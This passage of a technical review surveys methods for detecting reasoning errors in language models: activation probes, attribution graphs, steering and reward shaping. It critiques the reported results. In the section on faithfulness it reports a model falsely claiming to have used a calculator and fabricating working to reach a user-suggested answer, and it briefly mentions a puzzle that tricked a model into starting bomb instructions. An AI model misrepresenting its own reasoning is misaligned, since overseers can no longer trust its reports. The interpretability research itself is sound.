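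The miss rates are high partly because of the cutoff. Wrong traces were a minority, so a calibrated probe will seldom score a trace below 0.5, and a stricter cutoff would catch more wrong traces but also produce more false alarms. The difference between the groups, however, does not depend on the cutoff. When Subhnil and colleagues paired a near miss with a trace that became unrecoverable partway through, the probe gave the unrecoverable trace the higher score 76% of the time. Some of the difference in miss rates remained after they controlled for length, difficulty, answer position and the estimated chance of success at the start.

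One possible reason is that a model that can no longer reach the right answer has often settled on a wrong one, and its hidden states then resemble those of a model that has settled on the right one. This is speculative, because the rollouts show only that continuations fail, not that they all reach the same wrong answer.

Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same hidden states, using rollout success rates for wrong traces as labels. It reversed the order, giving the unrecoverable trace the better score in only 40% of pairs. The two probes also differed in architecture and training schedule, so the labels may not be the only cause. Still, the hidden states evidently contain enough information to rank these failures either way, and a developer who checks only overall accuracy would not notice which ranking a probe had learned.

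### A step's own error and the state of the trace

A label based only on the final answer doesn't show whether a step introduces an error or reasons soundly from an earlier one. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes for these two kinds of step in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, published in the Findings of the language-processing conference ACL. They treat hallucination as a state that a trace can enter and leave, whereas *The Weakest Link Tells It All* labels a trace as wrong from its first error onward.

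The questions came from existing sets of multi-hop and difficult reasoning problems, and each sentence counted as a step. Claude 4.5 labelled over 200,000 steps in traces from three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the 8B DeepSeek distillation, which is the only reasoning model of the three. It judged whether each sentence introduced incorrect or unsupported information, and whether the reasoning up to that point was in a hallucinated state.

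A common way to represent a long prefix is to average the hidden states of all its tokens. Lu and colleagues point out that this average stops responding as the trace grows. If step $t$ has $L_t$ tokens with an average of $m_t$, and the prefix now has $N_t$ tokens in total, the running average changes by

$$\bar h_t - \bar h_{t-1} = \frac{L_t}{N_t}\,\big(m_t - \bar h_{t-1}\big).$$

If all steps are the same length, the second step moves the average halfway towards its own value. The 32nd step, about where the distillation's traces ended, moves it only 3% of the way, so an error there barely changes the probe's input.

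They therefore average only over the current step, and give later tokens more weight because those tokens have had access to more of the sentence:

$$\tilde z_t = \sum_{j=1}^{L_t}\frac{e^{w_j}}{\sum_k e^{w_k}}\,h_{t,j}, \qquad w_j = \frac{j-1}{L_t-1}.$$

They then scale the result to length 1. The exponential weighting is quite gentle. Because $w_j$ only runs from 0 to 1, the last token always counts $e$ (about 2.7) times as much as the first. In a 20-token sentence, the first token has a weight of 2.9% and the last 7.9%, compared with 5% each under equal weights. Much of the improvement over the running average may therefore come from leaving out the earlier steps.

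The probe for the state of the trace uses the same vector together with the step probe's score. If $c_t$ is the step score and $s_t$ the state score, part of its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sync}} = \sum_t \max(0,\,c_t - s_t)^2\,c_t^2.$$

One part of the loss pushes the state score up after a high step score. A step score of 0.9 with a state score of 0.4 adds 0.2025 to the loss, while a step score of 0.3 with a state score of 0 adds only 0.008. A low step score with a high state score adds nothing, so the state score can stay high through a run of sound sentences. The rest of the loss compares the state score with Claude's labels and puts extra weight on the last step.

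These are the AUROCs for single steps and for the complete trace, with the running average for comparison:

| Task and method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, running average | 0.823 | 0.810 | 0.904 |
| Single steps, new method | 0.878 | 0.867 | 0.933 |
| Complete trace, running average | 0.611 | 0.787 | 0.913 |
| Complete trace, new method | 0.727 | 0.811 | 0.922 |

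The new method gained between 0.03 and 0.06 on every model when judging single steps, which fits the saturation argument. Its gains on complete traces varied much more, from almost 0.12 on Llama to less than 0.01 on the reasoning model. The gain on the reasoning model is smaller than the reported uncertainties, so a running average judged that model's complete traces about as well as the new method did.

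The high figures for the distillation should be read with some caution. Only about 14% of its steps were wrong, so a probe that never flagged an error would be about 86% accurate, compared with 93% for the new probe. The labels were also cleaner than natural ones, because Lu and colleagues used the correctness of the final answer to guide the labelling and then discarded traces whose labels changed in implausible ways, such as what they call a "severe logical epiphany". Real traces that go from muddled reasoning to the right answer without explanation may be the ones that are hard for a probe to classify.

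Early errors were the hardest to catch. On Llama, the step probes found about a third of the errors in the first third of a trace and over 80% of those in the last third, while about three-quarters of their alarms were correct throughout. A monitor that runs while a model is writing would ideally catch early errors best, since they have the most time to affect later steps. Position alone may explain some of the higher detection rate late in the trace. Errors were more frequent there, so a probe could learn to raise its estimate with every sentence and cross the alarm threshold more often near the end.

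In Lu and colleagues' examples, the state score rises quickly after a bad step and falls only after several good ones. They present this as an observation about hallucination, but part of the asymmetry may come from the training objective. The synchronisation term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sync}}$ can only push the state score up. The comparison with Claude's labels penalises a score that stays too high after a correction, but the synchronisation term has no counterpart that responds to good steps. Comparing how fast the score falls with and without the synchronisation term would show how much of the asymmetry comes from that term.

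### Training on whether the answer holds

Labels from a known solution or a strong model are expensive, and for many questions they are unavailable. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a test of answer stability. Its method, ARS, assumes that a small disturbance is more likely to change a model's answer when that answer is wrong.

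The method adds random noise to the hidden state of the reasoning trace's last token, in the second-to-last layer, and the model then writes its answer from the altered state. This is done six times for each trace, and the same model judges whether each new answer agrees with the original. Noise earlier in the trace tends to change the direction of the reasoning, and noise in the middle of the answer has little effect because the first words of the answer already restrict the rest.

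ARS then learns a linear map that turns the hidden state at the end of an answer into a shorter vector $z$. Training pulls the original answer's vector towards that of an agreeing answer $z^+$ and away from those of disagreeing answers $z^-$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\frac{e^{\text{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}+\sum_{z^-}e^{\text{sim}(z,z^-)/\tau}}.$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss changes with differences in similarity. With one disagreeing answer and $\tau = 0.5$, similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.26, while two equal similarities give 0.69. After training, the map works on a single answer without noise or repeated sampling, and any detector can use the resulting vectors.

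Zhang and colleagues compared detectors on plain hidden states and on the new vectors. These are the AUROCs for a probe trained on correctness labels:

| Questions | Qwen3-8B, plain | Qwen3-8B, ARS | DeepSeek distillation, plain | DeepSeek distillation, ARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.787 | 0.837 | 0.694 | 0.770 |
| TriviaQA | 0.866 | 0.916 | 0.488 | 0.875 |
| GSM8K | 0.779 | 0.899 | 0.726 | 0.776 |
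| MATH-500 | 0.670 | 0.782 | 0.689 | 0.800 |

ARS raised the score in every row. The jump on TriviaQA with the distilled model is probably not typical, because the probe started below 0.5, which should not happen with thousands of labelled examples, and another supervised method reached 0.857 on the same answers. The paper's most prominent figure, a gain of almost 0.2 on TruthfulQA, comes from contrast-consistent search, a detector that uses no correctness labels and scored only 0.669 on the plain states. The supervised probe gained 0.05 on the same questions.

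The claim that ARS needs no human annotation applies to the map, but the probe in the table still learns from correctness labels. Here, those labels came from a larger Qwen model. The researchers also used 100 validation examples per dataset to choose settings such as the layer and the amount of noise.

A linear map also cannot add information to a hidden state, so a suitable probe could in principle get the same information from the original vectors. The benefit must come from making the useful information easier to learn. That is plausible for MATH-500, where only 275 questions were left for training. It is less clear why the map helped on GSM8K, where the probe had more than 5,000 questions.

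The probe's performance depends heavily on the kind of disturbance. When the disturbance was the model's own paraphrase of its trace rather than added noise, the supervised probe's score on TruthfulQA fell to 0.494, far below the 0.787 for plain hidden states. A badly chosen agreement signal can therefore remove information that the hidden states already contained.

They also tested Sun and colleagues' detector, RHD, with its default settings. It scored between 0.51 and 0.62 on the two models, consistent with the modest results Fang and colleagues obtained.

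### Wrong answers that don't move

Zhang and colleagues give a bound on the error of a probe trained on ARS vectors:

$$\Pr(\hat y \ne y) \le C\,(1-\eta) + e_\alpha.$$

Here $\eta$ is how often the map places an agreeing answer closer to the original than a disagreeing one, and $C$ is a constant. The stability score $\alpha$ is the probability that an answer stays the same under the noise, and $e_\alpha$ is the lowest error rate achievable by labelling an answer correct when $\alpha$ exceeds some threshold. Better training can reduce the first term to zero but does not affect $e_\alpha$.

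Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right and stable, 20 are wrong and unstable, and 20 are wrong and just as stable as the right ones. The best threshold rejects the unstable errors and accepts everything else, so $e_\alpha$ is 0.2. The AUROC of the stability score is 0.75, which is the average of 1 for the unstable errors and 0.5, or chance level, for the stable ones.

To check that stability is informative, the researchers used it directly as a detector on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B and got 80.7% accuracy. This result is hard to judge without knowing how many questions the model answered correctly. One permitted threshold classifies every answer as right, which gives an error rate equal to the share of questions the model got wrong. The detector's 19.3% error rate is therefore good only if that share is clearly higher than 19.3%.

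Stable errors also provide no training signal. If all six disturbed answers agree with the original, the sum over $z^-$ is empty, the fraction equals 1 and the loss is zero, so the map learns nothing from that answer, whether it is right or wrong. A correctness label does mark the answer 29 as wrong, so a probe trained on such labels can learn that the model tends to fail on questions of this kind.

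Tan and colleagues tested probes trained on correctness labels on errors that a model repeated in every sample. The probes performed well above chance, while semantic entropy was close to chance or below it. The probes still did worse on these errors than on varying ones, even though the researchers used equal numbers of each. The researchers suggest that repeated errors may come from common misconceptions in the models' training data, but they did not test this.

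The problem may be harder for ARS than for repeated sampling, because ARS leaves the written trace in place. By the end of the leap-year trace, the text contains a rule, a derivation, a check and the words "The answer is 29". Noise added at that point will rarely stop the model from copying the number, even if a fresh attempt would have led to 28. A persuasive trace makes its answer stable whether or not the answer is correct. The AUROCs for ARS show that many wrong answers are less stable than this, but they combine stable and unstable errors. Reporting the two groups separately would show how much of the detector's success extends to hallucinated reasoning.

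## Circuit graphs of right and wrong steps

A probe might flag the leap-year trace as suspect, but its score would not show what the model had computed. Other researchers try to follow the computation, from the words the model has read to the next word it writes. This requires parts with recognisable functions, but a single neuron usually contributes to many unrelated functions.

### From a feed-forward block to a graph

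Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward block, the small network that works on each token separately. A transcoder is a readable stand-in for this block. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to imitate the block with a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time:

$$a(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad W_{\text{dec}}\,a(x) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx \text{MLP}(x).$$

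Here $x$ is the block's input, MLP is the original block, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $a(x)$ are called features. Researchers name a feature by reading texts that activate it, so one that is active on "times" and "product" might get the label "multiplication".

An attribution graph connects the input tokens, the active features and the candidates for the next token. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines the strength of a connection from a source $s$ to a target $t$ as

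$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is how strongly the source feeds the target on this input.

Suppose a model is working out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), has just written 5 + 9 = 14, and is about to write "Multiply" or "Add". In this example, with invented numbers, a feature for the leading "7 ×" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 towards "Multiply", so it contributes 1.2. A feature for the unfinished bracket has an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.3, so it contributes −0.6. The net contribution of 0.6 favours multiplying too early, even though the bracket feature is active. A graph could offer this kind of explanation, but a probe could not.

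A transcoder never matches its block exactly, so researchers usually add error nodes that make up the difference. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the corrected model then behaves identically to the original, but only on the input for which the errors were computed. Nobody can interpret an error node, so the more influence these nodes have, the less the graph explains.

### Classifying steps by their graphs

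Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built an error detector from such graphs and called it CRV (circuit-based reasoning verification). They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, because they expected the searching and backtracking of reasoning models to obscure the computation of a single step. The method has four stages:

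1. Train a transcoder for each of the model's 32 layers and substitute it for the feed-forward block. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps only the 128 most active ones for any token.
2. Build a graph at the last token of each step, tracing back from at most ten likely next tokens.
3. Prune the graph to the parts with the most influence on the output, then describe it with a fixed list of numbers. These include the number of features, their activations, their spread over layers, the density of connections and the length of paths.
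4. Train a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the step is right.

The model worked through randomly generated Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and school maths problems from GSM8K. For the first two, the researchers kept a step only when a larger Llama model and a program gave it the same label. For GSM8K, they used the larger model's labels and checked some of them by hand. They also dropped every step after the first error in each solution, so they did not have to decide how to label later steps that follow correctly from that error.

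These are the AUROCs for single steps:

| Detector | What it uses | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | Attribution graph | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| Energy | Overall size of the output scores | 0.511 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Highest probability | Confidence in the top token | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.549 |
| Chain-of-Embedding | Change of hidden state across layers | 0.510 | 0.694 | 0.536 |
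| Linear probe | Average hidden state of the step | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |

CRV came first on every task, by a wide margin on arithmetic. It would still be hard to use on arithmetic, because only 1.2% of the steps were wrong, and to catch 95% of those errors it has to flag 37% of the correct steps too. In 1,000 steps, it would catch about 11 errors and raise about 366 false alarms. The Boolean result is based on few errors, because only about 250 of the 126,624 steps (0.2%) were wrong and the test used only a fifth of the data.

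The margin over hidden states is probably too large. In their search for the linear probe's best layer, the researchers ended up with layer 0 on two of the three tasks. Layer 0 holds the token embeddings before the model has done any computation, so the average over a step is little more than a list of its words. Lu, Pan and colleagues' step probes reached 0.878 on a Llama model of the same generation and size, though on different questions. There is also evidence that sparse features don't generally make better classifier inputs. Subhnil and colleagues, who also trained a classifier of failure types on transcoder features, cite a comparison on 113 datasets in which probes on sparse autoencoder features did no better on average than logistic regression on the plain activations. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, however, while transcoders imitate a block.

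None of the baselines used the text of a step. A calculator would find many of the arithmetic errors, and the GSM8K labels came from a language model that read each step and had access to the right answer. On GSM8K, CRV was therefore trained to reproduce that model's judgments, and the comparison can't show that graphs reveal errors that reading the text would miss.

### What the classifier may be using

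A graph built at a given token traces the model's prediction of the next token. When the model writes 7 × 14 = 98, a graph built at the 98 traces the prediction of whatever follows it, perhaps a line break. Zhao and colleagues describe the graph of a step as an execution trace, like a log of the operations a program has carried out, but this graph includes the work that produced the 98 only as far as that work influences the next token.

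The researchers also built graphs at the last token before the step begins. On arithmetic, these gave an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.925 for graphs built after the step. On GSM8K, the earlier graphs gave 0.703 and the later ones 0.702. The paper reports a "clear and consistent advantage" for the later position, but across three measures and three tasks, the later graphs did better in five of the nine comparisons and the earlier ones in four. The classifier can evidently predict many errors before the model starts writing the faulty step. That could reflect a plan that is already going wrong, a difficult problem, or a late position in the solution.

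CRV may rely partly on a step's position, because one of the most predictive numbers on GSM8K is the total of active features. Each transcoder keeps 128 features per token, so with 32 layers every token adds about 4,096 to the total. If the total covers all the text so far, it is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, which is higher for later steps. On arithmetic, CRV kept its advantage among problems with the same number of operators, so the difficulty of the expression does not explain the whole result. The researchers did not compare steps at equal positions.

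The shape of the graph also mattered less than the paper's emphasis on "structural fingerprints" implies. Removing shape measures, such as density and path length, lowered the arithmetic AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909. Removing activation and influence statistics lowered it to 0.883, and removing a third group, which includes the top token's probability and the output's entropy, lowered it to 0.896. CRV therefore uses some of the same information about confidence as competing methods.

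If the classifier had learned what faulty arithmetic looks like inside the model, it should recognise faulty arithmetic in a word problem. It mostly did not:

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

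Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors look different in different domains. This is possible, since errors on GSM8K can come from misreading the story rather than miscalculating. But a classifier that had learned typical lengths or levels of confidence would also fail to transfer, because these differ between tasks. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance, which both explanations predict.

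### Two repaired steps

Llama got the earlier example, 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), wrong. After 5 + 9 = 14, it wrote 7 × 14 = 98 and ended with 105. CRV flagged the second step, and the researchers traced the signal to a very active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to that point and held the feature at zero. This time it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct.

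In the other case, −(5 + 4 × 9), the model reached 41 and then computed −1 − 41 = −42. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, the model instead wrote −1 × 41 = −41.

These repairs show that the features influence what the model writes, but they are weaker evidence that the features caused the errors. A last-layer feature for multiplication acts almost directly on the next word, so setting it to zero may only make "Multiply" less likely, and "Add" was the obvious alternative. The same change would presumably damage steps where multiplying is right. The researchers also knew the correct operation when they decided which feature to change and in which direction. Zhao and colleagues call this a proof of concept and give no success rate. Applying the same rule to all flagged steps and a sample of correct ones would show how often it repairs or creates errors.

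### A calculation, a guess and a convenient number

Graphs can also help with a different question, whether the written working matches what the model did. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic:

- Asked for the square root of 0.64, the model took the square root of 64, and the graph contained a path for that calculation.
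- Asked for the cosine of 23423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, and the researchers concluded that the model was guessing.
- In another problem with the same cosine, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer as 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it needed a cosine of 0.8. The graph ran backwards from the 4, through a division by 5, to the 0.8 that the model then presented as its calculation.

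The third case has the best support. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to reach the new one. In the square root case, suggesting other answers sometimes made the model reconsider, but it always returned to 8. Changing the suggestion requires no access to activations, so the model's outputs alone would have shown that its answer depended on the hint. The graph also shows the route by which the hint reached the intermediate number.

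The conclusion about the imaginary calculator depends on the absence of a calculation from the graph, but the graph is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have done some calculation they could not see, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present the successes. They also had a clear guess about each case before they looked.

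Probes may take less compute to find answers influenced by a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) report that probes can detect this influence in several model families even when the written reasoning doesn't reveal it, including from activations recorded before the reasoning starts.

### A false rule, applied faithfully

These graphs may not expose the error in the leap-year trace, because reasoning can be faithful and still wrong. If the model applies the false rule exactly as written, each written step will match an internal one, as in the graph for the square root. Conversely, a model that works backwards from a user's suggestion of 28 would produce the suspicious graph even though its answer is right.

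The error in the leap-year trace is also an omission, because the trace doesn't use the exception for century years. An attribution graph contains only active features, so a missing rule has no node. Lindsey and colleagues had this problem with a puzzle that tricked the model into spelling out "bomb" and starting to give instructions. The graph showed how the model produced the words but not why it failed to refuse at once. They compared the activations with those for a direct request and found two relevant features active at only about 30% and 10% of their usual strength. The same comparison could help with the leap-year trace only if the model had learned the exception.

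Some wrong answers may involve the opposite problem, in which the model hardly uses its written reasoning. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes a failure on a competition maths problem where the preference for the wrong token came overwhelmingly from sources such as the marker that opens the text, and very little from the reasoning in the prompt. This is a single example, and models often attend heavily to the opening marker when they answer correctly too, so linking this pattern to errors would require a comparison with right answers.

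### Short steps and long traces

The amount of computation the method needs is a serious obstacle to using it on reasoning models. Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders on text from a 10-billion-token collection with 32 high-end graphics processors, and then had to build a separate graph for every step. They describe the whole procedure as orders of magnitude more demanding than methods based on hidden states or outputs, and do not offer it as a practical monitor.

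The graphs also cover a smaller share of the active features as a trace gets longer. CRV allows at most 4,096 feature nodes per graph, and 4,096 features are active at each token. After 100 tokens, about 410,000 features have been active, and the graph can include 1% of them. After 10,000 tokens, it can include 0.01%. Most of the omitted features probably matter little to the next word, but some could easily represent a false premise from thousands of tokens earlier.

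Errors in the transcoders are harder to assess. Zhao and colleagues show that training converged but do not report how closely the modified model's predictions match the original's. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a transcoder can reproduce its layer's output well even if the assembled replacement doesn't behave like the original model. CRV's list of numbers includes the influence of error nodes, so part of its success could come from transcoders fitting unusual text badly. Interventions are also a problem because they would change the error terms. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found that predictions of an intervention's effect remain somewhat inaccurate if they keep the old error terms, even with exact values for the later features.

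Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, found a cheaper way to study a reasoning model, the same 7B DeepSeek distillation that Sun and colleagues used for the Reasoning Score. They kept the feed-forward blocks of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model from which DeepSeek's researchers made the distillation, and trained transcoders to supply only what the reasoning training had changed:

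$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(x).$$

This needs at most about 10 active features per token in each layer, while a full transcoder typically needs 20 to 200. The resulting model writes coherent traces of about 4,000 tokens on MATH500 and 13,000 on AIME 2025, similar to the original's. It typically recovers 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained from reasoning training. Even the best version's most likely next token differs from the original's at 9.2% of positions.

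Hu and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these features cut the length of responses by more than half, without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Much of the visible hesitation was therefore unnecessary for reaching the right answer, so hesitation features are a doubtful sign of genuine checking. Hu and colleagues did not try to detect errors, and their design would make some errors hard to trace. If the false leap-year rule came from the base model, for example, it would be in the blocks they left unchanged, which have no readable features.

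## Interventions: steering activations and training on the score

Developers would like to prevent reasoning errors as well as detect them. If a model's activations show that its reasoning is going wrong, changing those activations might correct it. Several groups have tried this during generation, while Sun and colleagues instead used the Reasoning Score as a reward during training.

### Why a predictor need not be a cause

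Suppose a model's hidden states encode that the Gregorian calendar is an unfamiliar topic, and the model often gets questions on unfamiliar topics wrong. A probe could use this information to predict the wrong answer in the leap-year trace. But removing this information wouldn't teach the model the exception for century years, so it would still answer 29. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cautions that probes test whether hidden states contain some information, regardless of whether the model uses it.

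Researchers test whether the model uses the signal in its activations by changing that signal while the model writes and comparing accuracy with and without the change. If accuracy rises, the signal, or something that changed along with it, affects the reasoning. If accuracy doesn't rise, the result is harder to interpret, because the edit may have followed the wrong direction or damaged other information in the same vector.

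### Steering along a probe's direction

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained linear probes, each on 100 maths problems, to predict from the last token of a trace whether its answer was wrong. The probes beat chance in all nine models, which had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with cross-validated AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.98. The AUROC was 0.88 for the only reasoning model, the 7B DeepSeek distillation. They also tested five of the probes on 200 other problems, where the AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.96.

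They then steered two ordinary Qwen models away from the "error direction" $\hat w$, which is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w.$$

If a hidden state has a component of 3 along this direction, a strength $\alpha$ of 1 sets the component to 0, a strength of 2 turns it into −3, and a strength of 8 turns it into −21. These are the accuracies:

| Strength | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
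|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 53% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 61% |
| 2 | 55% | 62% |
| 5 | 56% | 60% |
| 8 | 47% | 64% |

The strongest setting improved one model by 4 points and worsened the other by 6. With 100 problems, each figure would have a standard error of about 5 points, so most of these differences could be noise. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", and compare it to a thermometer, which can show a fever but not cure it.

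The formula weakens this test. If sound traces have negative components and faulty ones have positive components, a strength of 2 changes a sound trace's component from −3 to +3. Steering then pushes sound traces towards the error side as strongly as it pushes faulty ones away from it, so accuracy might stay the same even if the signal did affect the reasoning. Adding a fixed push in one direction, or steering only when the probe detects an error, would avoid this. Yuan and colleagues also trained the probes on rescaled hidden states and don't mention converting the weights back before steering. Without that conversion, the edit would follow a different direction from the one the probe uses.

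They regard activation patching as their strongest test. They took problems that the model sometimes solved and mixed hidden states from a correct trace into a new attempt. An equal mixture reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero, while full replacement reduced it only to 35%. Hidden states also encode what the model is about to write, so mixing two traces is a bit like averaging two sentences. The collapse shows that the mixture was unusable, but it gives little evidence about whether the error signal by itself matters. In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. That is the largest gain from any of their edits, but the figures fit a sample of 15 problems, which would make the gain two more correct answers.

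They also sampled up to 12 traces for each question and kept the one that the probe scored as least likely to be wrong. A diagnostic signal should be enough for this, even if it isn't causal. With 12 traces, the selected trace was right 62% of the time on the 3B model, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. On the 7B model, it was right 70% of the time, slightly less often than a random choice (72%). At least one trace was right for about 90% of the questions, so there was usually a correct trace to select. The 3B model's probe had an AUROC of 0.96 across questions, but its poor selection among traces for the same question suggests that much of this came from telling hard questions from easy ones.

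The reasoning model may have this problem too. When Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong traces of the same question, the wrong ones usually got higher error scores in the ordinary models. In the DeepSeek distillation, the difference was reversed but not significant, with only 14 usable questions. They also write that reinforcement learning doesn't close the gap between diagnosis and causation, but they report no steering or patching of the reasoning model. Subhnil and colleagues summarize the steering result more carefully, saying that steering did not consistently raise accuracy in two instruction-tuned models.

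### A more thorough search on a small model

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (*On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, 2026) looked for useful directions in a 3-million-parameter model that they trained from scratch on an arithmetic puzzle. The model receives six numbers and a target. It combines two numbers at a time and can return to an earlier state when it reaches a dead end. The remaining numbers in each state either can or cannot produce the target, so the researchers could label every state without rollouts or a judging model.

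In their example, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. They call 10 × 50 = 500 a good move because 500 − 75 = 425, and they call 6 × 75 = 450 a dead end. The second label is wrong, because 450 can still reach the target: 450 − (10 + 3 × (50 ÷ 10)) = 425. This may be a mistake only in the example, but if the label came from the dataset, other labels could be wrong too.

Probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of a trace. To steer the model, Nwadike and colleagues tried the probe's direction and two alternatives. One was the difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect traces. The other was a vector that they optimised directly to make a correct final answer more likely. They varied the place in the model, the point in the trace, the strength and the frequency of steering. These are some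 of the results for attention heads on 256 test problems:

| Direction | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 5 | 4 |
| Directly optimised | 5 | 3 |
| Probe, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

Applying the steering more often changed more answers, mostly for the worse. It also changed the length of traces and how often the model backtracked, so the edits had some effect. The optimised vector is the most informative test because it doesn't depend on a probe finding the right direction. The result comes from a tiny model that does one puzzle, and a larger model may represent correctness differently.

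Correctness may be a poor target for a single direction because the right continuation differs from question to question. The 2026 study *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* used a separate direction for each question, which made models answer correctly for the large majority of questions in 25 tasks. The directions were not shared between questions, even within a task. A direction that works for only one question may just carry information about its answer, and it would be of little use without a known way to build one for each new question.

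Steering has had more success with habits of reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues cite earlier studies in which suppressing excessive reflection and changes of approach raised accuracy. A habit such as reconsidering too often can be the same fault in many questions, so the same push can help with all of them. It wouldn't help with the leap-year trace, where the model needs a fact and not a better habit. (The feature edits that repaired two steps in circuit graphs were specific to each step.)

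### Adding the Reasoning Score to the reward

Yuan and colleagues suggest that training on a probe's output might succeed where steering failed, though they did not test it. Training changes the model's weights, so it doesn't require a direction that someone can edit directly. Sun and colleagues tried a version of this training with the Reasoning Score. They blame faulty steps on rewarding only the final answer, so they propose rewarding the steps too.

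Their method, GRPO-R, modifies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train reasoning models. GRPO samples several attempts at a question, then makes the tokens of attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those of attempts with below-average rewards less likely. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a correct answer earned 1 point, and following the required format earned up to 0.2 more.

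GRPO-R adds the score by reward shaping, which spreads extra rewards over the steps in a way that is meant to leave the best policy unchanged. (A policy is the model's way of choosing what to write.) Let $b_j$ be the bonus for step $j$, which is its Reasoning Score multiplied by a small weight, subject to a limit for overthinking. The shaped reward for the step is

$$\bar r_j = r_j + b_j - b_{j+1},$$

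where $r_j$ is the original reward, which is zero until the last step $K$, and the bonus after the last step is zero. GRPO-R credits the tokens in step $k$ with the rewards from that step onwards. Each later bonus enters this sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels except the step's own bonus:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{K}\bar r_j = r_K + b_k.$$

Suppose that a correct three-step trace has scores of 2, 3 and 1, and that the weight is 0.1. Ignoring the format points, the rewards are:

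| Step | Bonus | Shaped reward | Sum from this step onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 + 0.1 − 0 = 1.1 | 1.1 |

The last column is 1 point for the correct answer plus the bonus for that step. Apart from the standardisation that follows, GRPO-R is therefore equivalent to rewarding each step for its own depth. This is strange because RHD, the same researchers' detector, mostly left out average depth and otherwise counted it as a warning sign.

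Sun and colleagues describe the limit on overthinking in two incompatible ways. In the main text, a score above the threshold of 4 gets no bonus, but in the implementation appendix it gets the same bonus as a score of exactly 4. With a weight of 0.1, a step that scores 6 would get a bonus of 0 under the first rule and 0.4, the maximum, under the second. Only the first rule discourages overthinking, because the second keeps the bonus at its maximum however far the score rises above 4.

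### What happens to the guarantee

The claim that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged comes from a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell. The proof works because the bonus left over after cancellation is fixed before the model makes the choice it accompanies. If the bonus for step 2 depended only on the text before step 2, it would be the same whatever the model wrote next, so it couldn't favour one continuation over another. In GRPO-R, the bonus seems to be the score of step 2 itself, which depends on what the model writes there. This lets it encourage deeper steps, but also means the best policy can change. A bonus covered by the proof could speed up learning, but it couldn't make the best policy reason more deeply.

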